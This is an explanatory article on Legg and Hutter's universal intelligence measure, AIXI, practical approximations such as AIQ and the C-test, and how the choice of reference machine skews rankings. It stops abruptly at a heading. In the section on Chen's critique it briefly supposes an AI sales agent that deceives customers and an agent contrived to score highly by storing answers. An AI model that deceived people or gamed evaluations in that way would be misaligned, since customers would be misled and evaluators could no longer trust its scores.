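# Goal achievement across environments as a measure of cognitive capability

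## What it means to measure intelligence by success

Goal achievement across environments is a way of defining and measuring intelligence by results. An agent counts as more intelligent the better it achieves goals across many kinds of situation. The idea has roots in a century of psychology, and it appeals to researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) because it applies to anything whose behaviour we can observe, whether a person, a rat or a computer program. Its best-known wording comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which defines intelligence as a measure of an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The paper turns this definition into a formula, a weighted sum of an agent's expected success over all the environments that a computer could simulate. Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about how much such a score reveals about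 an agent's ability to think.

### Agents, environments and rewards

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives information, acts on it, and can do better or worse at some goal. The environment is the situation the agent acts in, including the rule for which outcomes count as success. Legg and Hutter illustrate both with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, its guesses are its actions, and the coins, tosses and payouts make up the environment. After each toss, the environment returns an observation (how the coins landed) and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing, here $1 or $0.

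Suppose an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each. The agent does best by guessing "one" in every round, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin instead lands heads four times in five, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so the agent should guess "two". An agent that keeps a tally will eventually notice the bias and switch, which an agent that can only guess "one" cannot do. With fair coins, however, the two agents earn about the same. The definition requires a wide range of environments because we cannot tell from the score in a single game whether an agent can learn or has a fixed habit that happens to fit.

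Legg and Hutter use rewards because they did not want to assume that a machine would understand an explanation of its goal as a person would. Animal trainers use food for a similar reason, since they cannot explain the goal to a dog. Formally, the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter concede that when an agent does badly, it is hard to tell whether it failed to solve the task or failed to work out what the task was.

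In this set-up, an agent is whatever picks the next action given everything that has happened so far. It could be a program, a person pressing buttons, or a routine that reads out the digits of some number. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out any description of how an agent works inside. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and leave open which capacities produce it. Most objections to the definition start from that choice.

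Legg and Hutter judge an agent's intelligence by whether it chooses the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows, not by whether it succeeds on any one occasion. In another of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by answering yes, and the questioner keeps it if the player answers no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers yes, but on that round a player who answers yes is shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might answer no and live. Legg and Hutter attribute this to "dumb luck" and still consider the sensible player more intelligent. Over enough environments, the better choices should lead to greater success on average.

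### Where the definition came from

The wording distills older definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 of them: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter themselves. They identified three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's ability to succeed or profit with respect to some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" is typical. If an agent has to learn, its environment must contain things it could not have foreseen, which leads naturally to the phrase "a wide range of environments".

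The agreement among the definitions is real, but selection made it look closer than it is. *Universal Intelligence* bases its argument mainly on ten definitions by psychologists, which Legg and Hutter grouped together because they saw a similar perspective in them. Other definitions in the larger collection differ. The computer scientist John McCarthy restricted intelligence to "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which leaves out whatever an agent achieves through strength or money. The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral", while George Stoddard, also a psychologist, listed "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity. A successful swindler can be as intelligent as anyone on Burt's view, but that is at least doubtful on Stoddard's. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention morality, so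 it is closer to Burt's on this point.

### Performance, capability and propensity

Performance is what an agent scores on given tasks. Capability is the level of cognitive demand the agent can meet, which evaluators have to infer from its performance. Propensity is what the agent tends to do, rather than what it can do.

A system's success does not always reflect its capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that assigns staff to tasks. The system is good at finding the most productive allocation, but a gender or age bias makes its allocations unfair or wasteful, so it performs poorly despite its capability. The paper also describes a hypothetical system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which will do worse at persuasion than an equally skilled manipulator. In this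 case, a propensity most people would call a vice raises the score without any extra capability.

One way to infer capability from performance is to grade the tasks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates each test question from 0 to 5 by how much of a given capability it demands. Level 0 means the question does not require the capability, level 1 is a demand most adults would meet, and level 5 is one only a small minority would meet. If a system mostly succeeds up to level 3 and mostly fails above it, its capability is about 3, and that figure should not depend much on how many easy questions the test contains.

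In this model, more capability never hurts an agent, but an agent can have too much or too little of a propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average payoff, at $15 compared with $10 and $5. A very cautious agent takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so both accept a lower average payoff even if they can do the arithmetic. Their statistical model of propensities therefore gives each task a range of propensity levels that lead to success. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since written rating scales for 28 propensities, including cooperativeness and Machiavellianism (the disposition to manipulate others for one's own ends).

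### Tests and what they measure

A definition of intelligence states what intelligence is, while a test is a procedure that someone can carry out with limited time and resources. Legg and Hutter's definition covers infinitely many environments, so any test can only sample from them. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring removed the distinction between definition and test by defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Most researchers want to keep the two separate so that they can ask whether a test is any good.

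Whether success measures intelligence is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the idea for attributes that nobody can observe directly, which they called constructs. Suppose that scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The claim that the scores predict sweating needs no further defence. If a psychologist claims that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, however, more evidence is needed, because it might measure academic ambition instead and no single result can settle which. A correlation with friends' ratings of how tense the students are would support the anxiety reading, and the absence of any correlation with career aims would count against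 ambition.

A measure can also come to correct the judgments it was first checked against. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. It proved more consistent, physicists found a theory to explain it, and now we trust it over our hands. Cronbach and Meehl thought that intelligence tests had similarly begun as a substitute for teachers' opinions and become a check on them. So a surprising result doesn't by itself refute a measure, but the measure needs independent support before anyone should prefer it to common sense.

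AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, often lack evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots, and found that only 53.4% of the articles gave any such evidence. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists ways a benchmark can fail, including test questions that appear in a model's training data, wrong answer keys, and scores that shift when the names in an arithmetic problem change.

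### Why IQ does not carry over to machines

The IQ test is the obvious model for a test of intelligence. Alfred Binet's original 1905 test had 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and compared each child with others of the same age. An early version of IQ divided a child's "mental age" by their actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests place people on a bell curve with an average of 100. Both versions measure how well a person does relative to other people.

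Such a short test can be informative because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even quite different ones. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, full-scale IQ tests typically combine 11 to 17 measures, and a single statistical factor consistently accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Psychologists call this factor *g*, for general. It summarises the correlations between people's scores but does not by itself explain them. Even so, it allows researchers to infer from people's test performance how well they are likely to do on many tasks the test doesn't include.

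Neither rank within a population nor the general factor *g* can be relied on to measure machine intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the spread keeps changing as technology advances. A machine's rank in a population therefore means little, so they wanted an absolute scale. Ranking machines among humans is no better. Chen (2026) observes in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that a step from 50 to 55 on the human scale might be a large advance for an AI system. As for *g*, engineers have built programs specifically to solve IQ problems, and these programs' scores are no evidence of ability on other tasks. Language models do show a dominant common factor across benchmarks, but Kearns found that it appears to be a proxy for model size.

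Even among people, a test score can diverge from the construct it is meant to measure. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compared Austrian test-takers from 2005, 2011 and 2018. Scores rose over the period, but the correlations between parts of the test, which are the evidence for *g*, weakened.

### What would make a definition good

If a definition is to replace IQ, something has to count for or against it. The usual yardstick comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who studied how scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one. He proposed four criteria, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* sets out:

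- Similarity: the new concept fits most of the cases that people used the old one for.
- Exactness: clear rules govern its use.
- Fruitfulness: it helps researchers to state laws and to connect with established theories.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other criteria allow.

The similarity requirement allows a new concept to differ somewhat from the ordinary one. People once called whales fish, but biologists excluded them because a narrower concept was more useful. Carnap thought no replacement was uniquely correct, only better or worse for a purpose. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary words. Strawson's objection still matters here, because a measure could be exact and useful but no longer measure intelligence.

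*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) applied the criteria to definitions of AI. Chen has now applied them to six definitions of intelligence, looking for one that works for both humans and machines.

| Intelligence as | Main merit | Main fault, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Easy to test, with a long record of use on people | A machine's score may not carry over to anything outside the test |
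| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI researchers already work | What counts as complex varies from one solver to another |
| Maximising reward | Simple, and productive in machine learning | Human and machine rewards have no common scale |
| Adapting to many environments | Simple, and widely accepted among experts | Too broad, and nobody can test every environment |
| Learning efficiently | Easy to test, and looks past the advantage of having more data | Ranks children above adults |
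| Predicting accurately | Explains a lot, and researchers can test it | Does not explain how predictions turn into benefits |

Chen's proposal combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. Legg and Hutter's definition falls in the fourth row, and Chen's verdict on that row seems partly unfair to them. Chen objects that viruses and tardigrades (microscopic animals that survive freezing) would count as intelligent because they adapt so well. That is a problem for defining intelligence as "adaptation", but a tardigrade would do badly in the coin game and in most other environments with a goal. Chen also thinks that adaptation neglects planning, but Legg and Hutter add up reward over an agent's whole future, so planning raises an agent's score. The objection about testing does apply to their definition, because whoever samples the environments decides in part which agents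 score well.

One of Chen's cases raises a more basic problem than the choice of sample. An AI agent achieves high sales by deceiving customers, with no grasp of the ethics or the consequences. Should it get a high rating for intelligence? This is an antisocial agent, one that reaches its goals by harming, deceiving or exploiting others. Its capability may be real, since some deceptions take skill, or it may owe its sales only to a willingness to lie. A contrived agent is one that somebody has built or selected to score highly without the flexible reasoning that the score was supposed to reveal, for instance by storing the answers in advance. Since both kinds of agent do well by the measure, the question is whether success at reaching goals in many environments shows cognitive capability.

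## The formal measure and how it ranks agents

Legg and Hutter specified how an agent and an environment exchange signals, what counts as success in a single environment, which environments to include, and how much weight each gets. They call the resulting number the agent's universal intelligence and write it Υ (capital upsilon).

### Success in one environment

The agent and the environment take turns, starting with the environment, which sends the agent an observation and a reward. Every signal comes from a finite list, and every reward is a number between 0 and 1. A simple environment might have three possible signals: "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with a reward of 1, and "hot" with a reward of 0.3.

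The agent (π) is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The environment (μ) is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. In the coin game, an agent that always guesses "one" gives that action a probability of 1 after every history. Because both rules can depend on the whole history, an environment can change over time or react to something the agent did a thousand rounds earlier.

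The agent should collect as much reward as possible, but which agent has collected more can depend on when the totals are compared. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and leads after that.

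Researchers usually discount future rewards, which means shrinking each reward by a fixed factor for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten rounds away counts as about 0.42, and planning more than about 20 rounds ahead brings almost no benefit. Legg and Hutter did not want to build in a planning horizon, because for any horizon some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's success in an environment, V, is then its expected total reward over its whole future, which always lies between 0 and 1.

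The coin game does not qualify as it stands, since a player can keep winning dollars forever. A version with a prize of 0.5 in the first round, 0.25 in the second, and so on would qualify, and with fair coins an agent that always guesses "one" would have a V of 0.5. Half of the available reward depends on the first guess, so an agent gains little by learning slowly. In other environments, the rewards come later. Because each environment has its own schedule of rewards, the measure needs no general rule for how much weight to give future rewards.

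### Which environments count, and how much

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards stay within the cap. They exclude incomputable environments because most have no finite description, so nobody could use them in a test, and they contain little structure that an agent could learn. A computable environment can still involve chance, because the definition only requires that a program can compute the probability of each outcome. For a fair coin, a short program can do this even though no program can predict the tosses. No known law of physics is incomputable in this sense, so the restriction may exclude nothing that an agent could encounter.

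Computable environments can't all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) make the same point in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, noting that nobody can pick a whole number at random with every number equally likely.

Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. An IQ test that marks 10 as correct rewards the use of Occam's razor. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has the same problem, because many hypotheses fit what it has observed. If simple environments count for more, an agent that favors simple hypotheses will do better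 on average.

To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a long random string has high complexity because generally no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, called the reference machine, so the choice of machine can change how agents rank.

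An environment of complexity K receives a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. If we wrote a program by tossing a coin for every bit, 2^(−K) is the probability that we would hit on one particular program of K bits. On the reference machines that Legg and Hutter use, no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, which ensures that all the weights together add up to at most 1. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

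Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ in the set. In words, we take the agent's expected total reward in each environment, multiply it by the environment's weight, and add up the results. The score lies between 0 and 1.

### An example with three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist earns the maximum reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns something in all three.

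| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Added to specialist's score | Added to generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| Total | | | | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The generalist scores about seven times as much as the specialist, mostly because simple environments carry extra weight. With equal weights, the generalist's average reward would be 0.40 and the specialist's 0.33, so breadth accounts for only a small part of the lead. An agent that earns the maximum reward in the 2-bit environment and nothing elsewhere is just as narrow as the specialist, but it scores 0.25 and beats the generalist. The formula favours breadth only to the extent that an agent needs it to collect reward across the many simple environments.

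Critics have questioned the weights for this sort of reason. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) says they may overemphasize the simplest tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to performance in many different environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Legg and Hutter's argument does have a gap here, because even if an agent ought to prefer simple hypotheses, it doesn't follow that success in simple environments is better evidence of its intelligence. That step is easier to accept if the situations agents actually face tend to be simple.

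### Complexity is not difficulty

A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that has a rich set of relationships between actions and observations but returns the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It is complex because any program that describes it must be long, but it is as easy as possible because even an agent that does nothing gets the maximum reward. On their account, a problem is difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex.

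The measure weights environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the environment works. An agent could do well with a poor model of its environment if the parts it gets wrong have no effect on reward. Weighting by difficulty would therefore not favor agents that choose the simplest hypothesis.

Some environments give reward no matter what the agent does, and they add the same amount to every agent's score. Even an agent with no ability therefore scores above zero, so a small positive value of Υ is not by itself a sign of intelligence.

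### How simple agents rank

Nobody can calculate the full sum, but it is possible to argue that some agents would score higher than others. Legg and Hutter do this for a series of increasingly sophisticated agents to check that the formula ranks them sensibly.

A random agent chooses every action by chance. It cannot exploit even the simplest regularity, so it ranks last among agents that are not trying to fail. An agent that tried to fail could score lower, but it might need considerable capability, since it would have to work out what earns reward in order to avoid it.

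The next agent keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the highest average for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Many environments have some structure it can use, and Legg and Hutter conclude that it beats the random agent in almost all of them.

The table-builder still misses some very simple patterns. In one environment the agent can go up or down, and it earns a reward only when its action differs from the previous one. The best strategy is to alternate, which the table-builder cannot learn because its table has no entry for its own last action. A learner with memory can learn it because its table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards.

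Memory alone does not help with tasks that require planning. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. From the top it always slides down in the next round, which earns 16 times as much as resting in that round would. Climbing and then sliding earns over five times as much as resting for two rounds. But a learner that looks only at the next reward will stay at the bottom, because resting immediately earns more than climbing. A learner with foresight adds up its estimates for the next two rewards, so it climbs. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it above the learner that has only memory.

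The order is plausible, but they did not prove it, and an agent with a higher score need not do better in every environment. On the slide, where rewards halve every round, an agent that always rests earns less than a fifth of the maximum. An agent that acts at random climbs about half the time it is at the bottom and earns about two-thirds. The random agent would probably beat both of the short-sighted learners here, even though the slide is simple and so has a relatively large weight. Longer memory also has a drawback, because a bigger table takes longer to fill.

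Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low. It plays chess superbly, but chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add less than 10^(−300) to Υ. Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue below the table-builder, which can pick up basic regularities in many environments. They point out that if the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

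Legg and Hutter do not rank humans. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information, and most computable environments look nothing like the world human senses evolved for. Legg and Hutter speculate that some machine learning algorithms might score not far below humans, or even above them. Anyone sure that people are more intelligent than those algorithms could take that as a reason to doubt the measure.

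### AIXI, the agent at the top

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised several years before the measure. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is. Before it has observed anything, it gives each hypothesis the same weight as the formula does, 2^(−K). It then repeats three steps in every round:

1. It updates the probability of each hypothesis in light of the latest observation and reward.
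2. It works out how much total reward it can expect from each available action, taking into account every possible future and how it would act in each one.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

Suppose again that there are only three environments, of 2, 3 and 5 bits. AIXI starts with odds of 8 to 4 to 1. If the first observation is impossible in the 2-bit environment, AIXI rules that environment out. If the observation is equally likely in the other two, their odds remain 4 to 1, and AIXI plans mainly for the 3-bit environment but still allows for the 5-bit one.

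*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, explains that AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to increase its later reward enough to make exploring worthwhile. AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for when to explore, and it stops once it is sufficiently sure of its environment.

AIXI maximises expected reward across all the environments, weighted by simplicity. This is also what Υ measures, so AIXI's top ranking is not independent evidence that the formula captures intelligence. Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to fit AIXI. A separate proof is more informative. It shows that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. AIXI still does not earn the most reward in every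 environment. An agent built for chess would beat it at first, because AIXI would have to discover the rules.

No computer can run AIXI, because doing so requires knowing the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Genewein and colleagues describe a further problem that follows from this. AIXI considers only computable environments, and it is not computable itself, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of its surroundings or represent another AIXI. According to Genewein and colleagues, a recent extension of the theory addresses both problems.

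### What the measure achieves

Υ is an absolute measure, unlike IQ, because an agent's score does not depend on how other agents perform. In principle it puts a random agent, a rat, a person and AIXI on one scale. It also does not treat human abilities as the standard, since its environments and weights come from the theory of computation rather than from a list of tasks that people consider important. Genewein and colleagues use the score to describe machine intelligence as a continuum that ends at AIXI, with human-level AI and superintelligence along it, but they do not calculate a score for any real system.

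Since the definition ignores how an agent works, two agents that always act alike get the same score, even if one reasons and the other looks up its answers in an enormous table. The score also ignores efficiency. Schaul and colleagues regard this as a major limitation, because an agent could score highly in theory while needing so much computation that in practice it would never act. Legg and Hutter left out efficiency deliberately. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent than the human.

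The example is persuasive about brain size, but less so about computing time. Most real tasks have deadlines, and an agent that takes a century to choose a chess move can't play chess. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, however long that takes. Schaul and colleagues propose measuring the reward each agent collects in a fixed amount of time. They warn against dividing reward by the time used, since an agent could then score well by acting randomly and extremely fast.

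### Why nobody can compute it

To be certain of an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, we would have to show that no program shorter than the one we have found produces it. We cannot settle this by running all the shorter programs, because some of them will run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which ones. A program that produces the environment therefore shows that its complexity is no higher than the program's length, but in general we cannot rule out a shorter one.

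Legg and Hutter accept this drawback for the sake of a good definition, and compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Similarly, someone could build an agent to do well in any particular sample of environments. Legg and Hutter consider this a flaw in the test, not the definition. But comparing real agents requires tests, so any practical comparison has this flaw.

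### Sampling programs as environments

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a test that a computer can run, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates environments by writing programs at random, one bit at a time. Each extra bit halves the chance of getting a particular program, so the sampling favours simple environments, which have short programs, without anyone having to calculate their complexity. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

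This saves a lot of computation. In an earlier test, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. But Legg and Veness knew only the length of one program that produced each environment, not the environment's true complexity.

They wrote the environments in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction for producing random values. They allowed each program 1,000 steps of computation per round and discarded any that took longer. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100. A random bit determined whether all the rewards in an environment had their signs reversed, so a random agent's expected score was zero. This removes the unearned reward that complicates the original scale.

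Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per environment, the order from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which picks every action by chance.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action but ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation.
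4. Q(λ), which also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ), which in addition adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a scaled-down approximation of AIXI that builds a limited model of its environment and plans by sampling possible futures.

Legg and Veness expected this order. It is evidence for the measure, since the order could have come out differently, but the test was not severe. All the agents except Random were general-purpose learners, and none was a specialist like Deep Blue. Legg and Veness also searched for the settings at which each learner performed best. They acknowledged that no experiment of this kind can show that a test of intelligence is correct.

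The ranking also depended on how long the agents had to learn. With shorter runs, every learner's score fell. MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more elaborate model took longer to train, while the other agents stayed in the same order. A more powerful learner can therefore score below a simpler one if it has too little time, a possibility missing from the informal arguments about memory and foresight. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning consistently raised its score. Letting it build a larger model seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point, though the results were too noisy to be sure.

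Later work supports the test in part. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments and got similar results for Freq and the three versions of Q-learning, but different values for MC-AIXI. Legg and Veness had found that small changes to the set-up made little difference to the ranking, but Vadinský found that the number of available actions had some effect and that the test was sensitive to its settings. He also suggested that the environments might not yet be complex enough.

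A later experiment by Vadinský and Zeman (2024), reported in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, supports this. They tested two methods that train neural networks by trial and error. With enough training, the methods' best scores were comparable to those of ordinary Q-learning, a technique from 1989. The likely explanation is that most short BF programs give neural networks no chance to use the advantages they have in rich environments such as video games. Nearly 40% of the programs in Legg and Veness's environment distribution had ten symbols or fewer.

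### Measuring complexity with a time limit

Another way to avoid the problem is to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that runs too long then cannot have the lowest total, so the search for the best program can stop.

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Levin's measure in 1998 to build the C-test, in which people or machines continue sequences of letters. Legg and Hutter reproduce some of its questions. In one, the sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. In another, the sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves a series that runs backwards through the alphabet with one that runs forwards two letters at a time.

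*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) updates the C-test by using a language model as the reference machine. The program is a prompt in ordinary language, such as a description of the pattern, and it counts as short if the model can easily predict its wording from the sequence so far. A question's complexity also includes the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes to reach the answer. The twelve language models tested did worse on questions with higher complexity, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Complexity can therefore predict a question's difficulty quite well, at least for sequences.

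These tests cover only part of what Υ measures. In the C-test, nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next, so it never needs to explore or give up a reward now for a larger one later. An agent could therefore be excellent at continuing sequences and still fail to climb the slide for the delayed reward.

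## Why a wide range of environments is not a neutral choice

Legg and Hutter intended their weights to come from the theory of computation, not from anyone's opinion about which tasks matter. But the formula doesn't specify a reference machine, and changing the machine can change how the same agents rank.

### The same agents on another machine

In the example with three environments, the complexities were 2, 3 and 5 bits, and the generalist scored 0.22 to the specialist's 0.03. If we switch to a reference machine with a built-in command for the third environment, that environment's complexity drops to 1 bit, while the other two rise to 4 and 5 bits. Both agents behave as before and earn the same rewards.

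| Environment | Old weight | New weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Added to specialist's new score | Added to generalist's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Second | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Third | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| Total | | | | | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The specialist now scores about five times as much as the generalist.

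Switching from one universal machine to another raises the complexity of any object by at most the length of a translator program, which lets the new machine run programs written for the old one. A 50-bit translator hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million bits. But an environment's weight halves with every extra bit, so 50 bits can change it by a factor of about a quadrillion. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could change how agents rank.

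Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) shows how much the choice of machine can skew the weights given to environments. For any environment, one can build a machine on which the one-symbol program "1" produces it. Programs that start with between one and ten zeros followed by a 1 never finish. If a program starts with eleven zeros, the machine ignores them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have a weight below 0.001.

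If the chosen environment is chess and Deep Blue wins nearly every game, Deep Blue scores close to 0.5. That easily outranks the table-builder, which Legg and Hutter had placed above it. The sum still covers every computable environment, but only chess has any real effect on the score.

### How a fixed habit can beat AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved more general results in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable agent, there is a reference machine on which its intelligence score is as close as we like to the highest possible on that machine. This includes an agent that does nothing, since such an agent is computable. AIXI, defined for one machine, can score as close as we like to the minimum when we measure it on another.

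The result about AIXI is easier to see. On its own machine, AIXI takes some particular first action, say "left". Now consider an environment in which going left in the first round leads to no reward, and any other action leads to the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call these outcomes hell and heaven. They choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI goes left and scores at most 0.001, despite its ability to learn, because the first action determines all later rewards. Any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.999.

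The result about other agents relies on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent starts with, and AIXI takes its prior from its reference machine. The construction has four steps:

1. Choose any computable habit, such as always pressing the left button.
2. Define a punishing environment. As long as the agent keeps to the habit, this environment behaves just like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to zero forever.
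3. Choose a machine that gives the punishing environment about 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture about 1%. Every environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate reference machine.
4. Let AIXI act with this machine's prior. While it keeps to the habit, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, so nothing AIXI sees can make it less afraid of punishment.

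AIXI is now about 99% sure that departing from the habit will earn it nothing, so it values any departure at less than 0.01. It will keep to the habit as long as it expects the habit to earn more than that, even if another action would earn far more. Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward for each correct prediction. If the habit gets only every third bit right, AIXI will keep to it and do worse than someone tossing a coin.

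If we use the dogmatic machine to define the measure itself, the habit scores almost as well as any agent can. The best agent on this measure is AIXI with the dogmatic prior, and it imitates the habit. The habit ranks near the top because the new measure lowers the scores of agents that behave differently, not because the habit earns more reward than it did on the ordinary measure.

Prediction alone does not have this problem. A forecaster sees each outcome whatever it predicted, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can stop it from ever trying the action that would prove the prior wrong. Forcing the agent to explore more can help, although it does not fix the measure. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best possible on any machine, but it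 has to take actions it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of machine. The proof that AIXI converges to the best possible performance does not remove this dependence, because it requires a set of environments in which a single agent can eventually do as well as possible everywhere. They point out that the set of all computable environments does not meet this condition.

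### Why equal weights do not help

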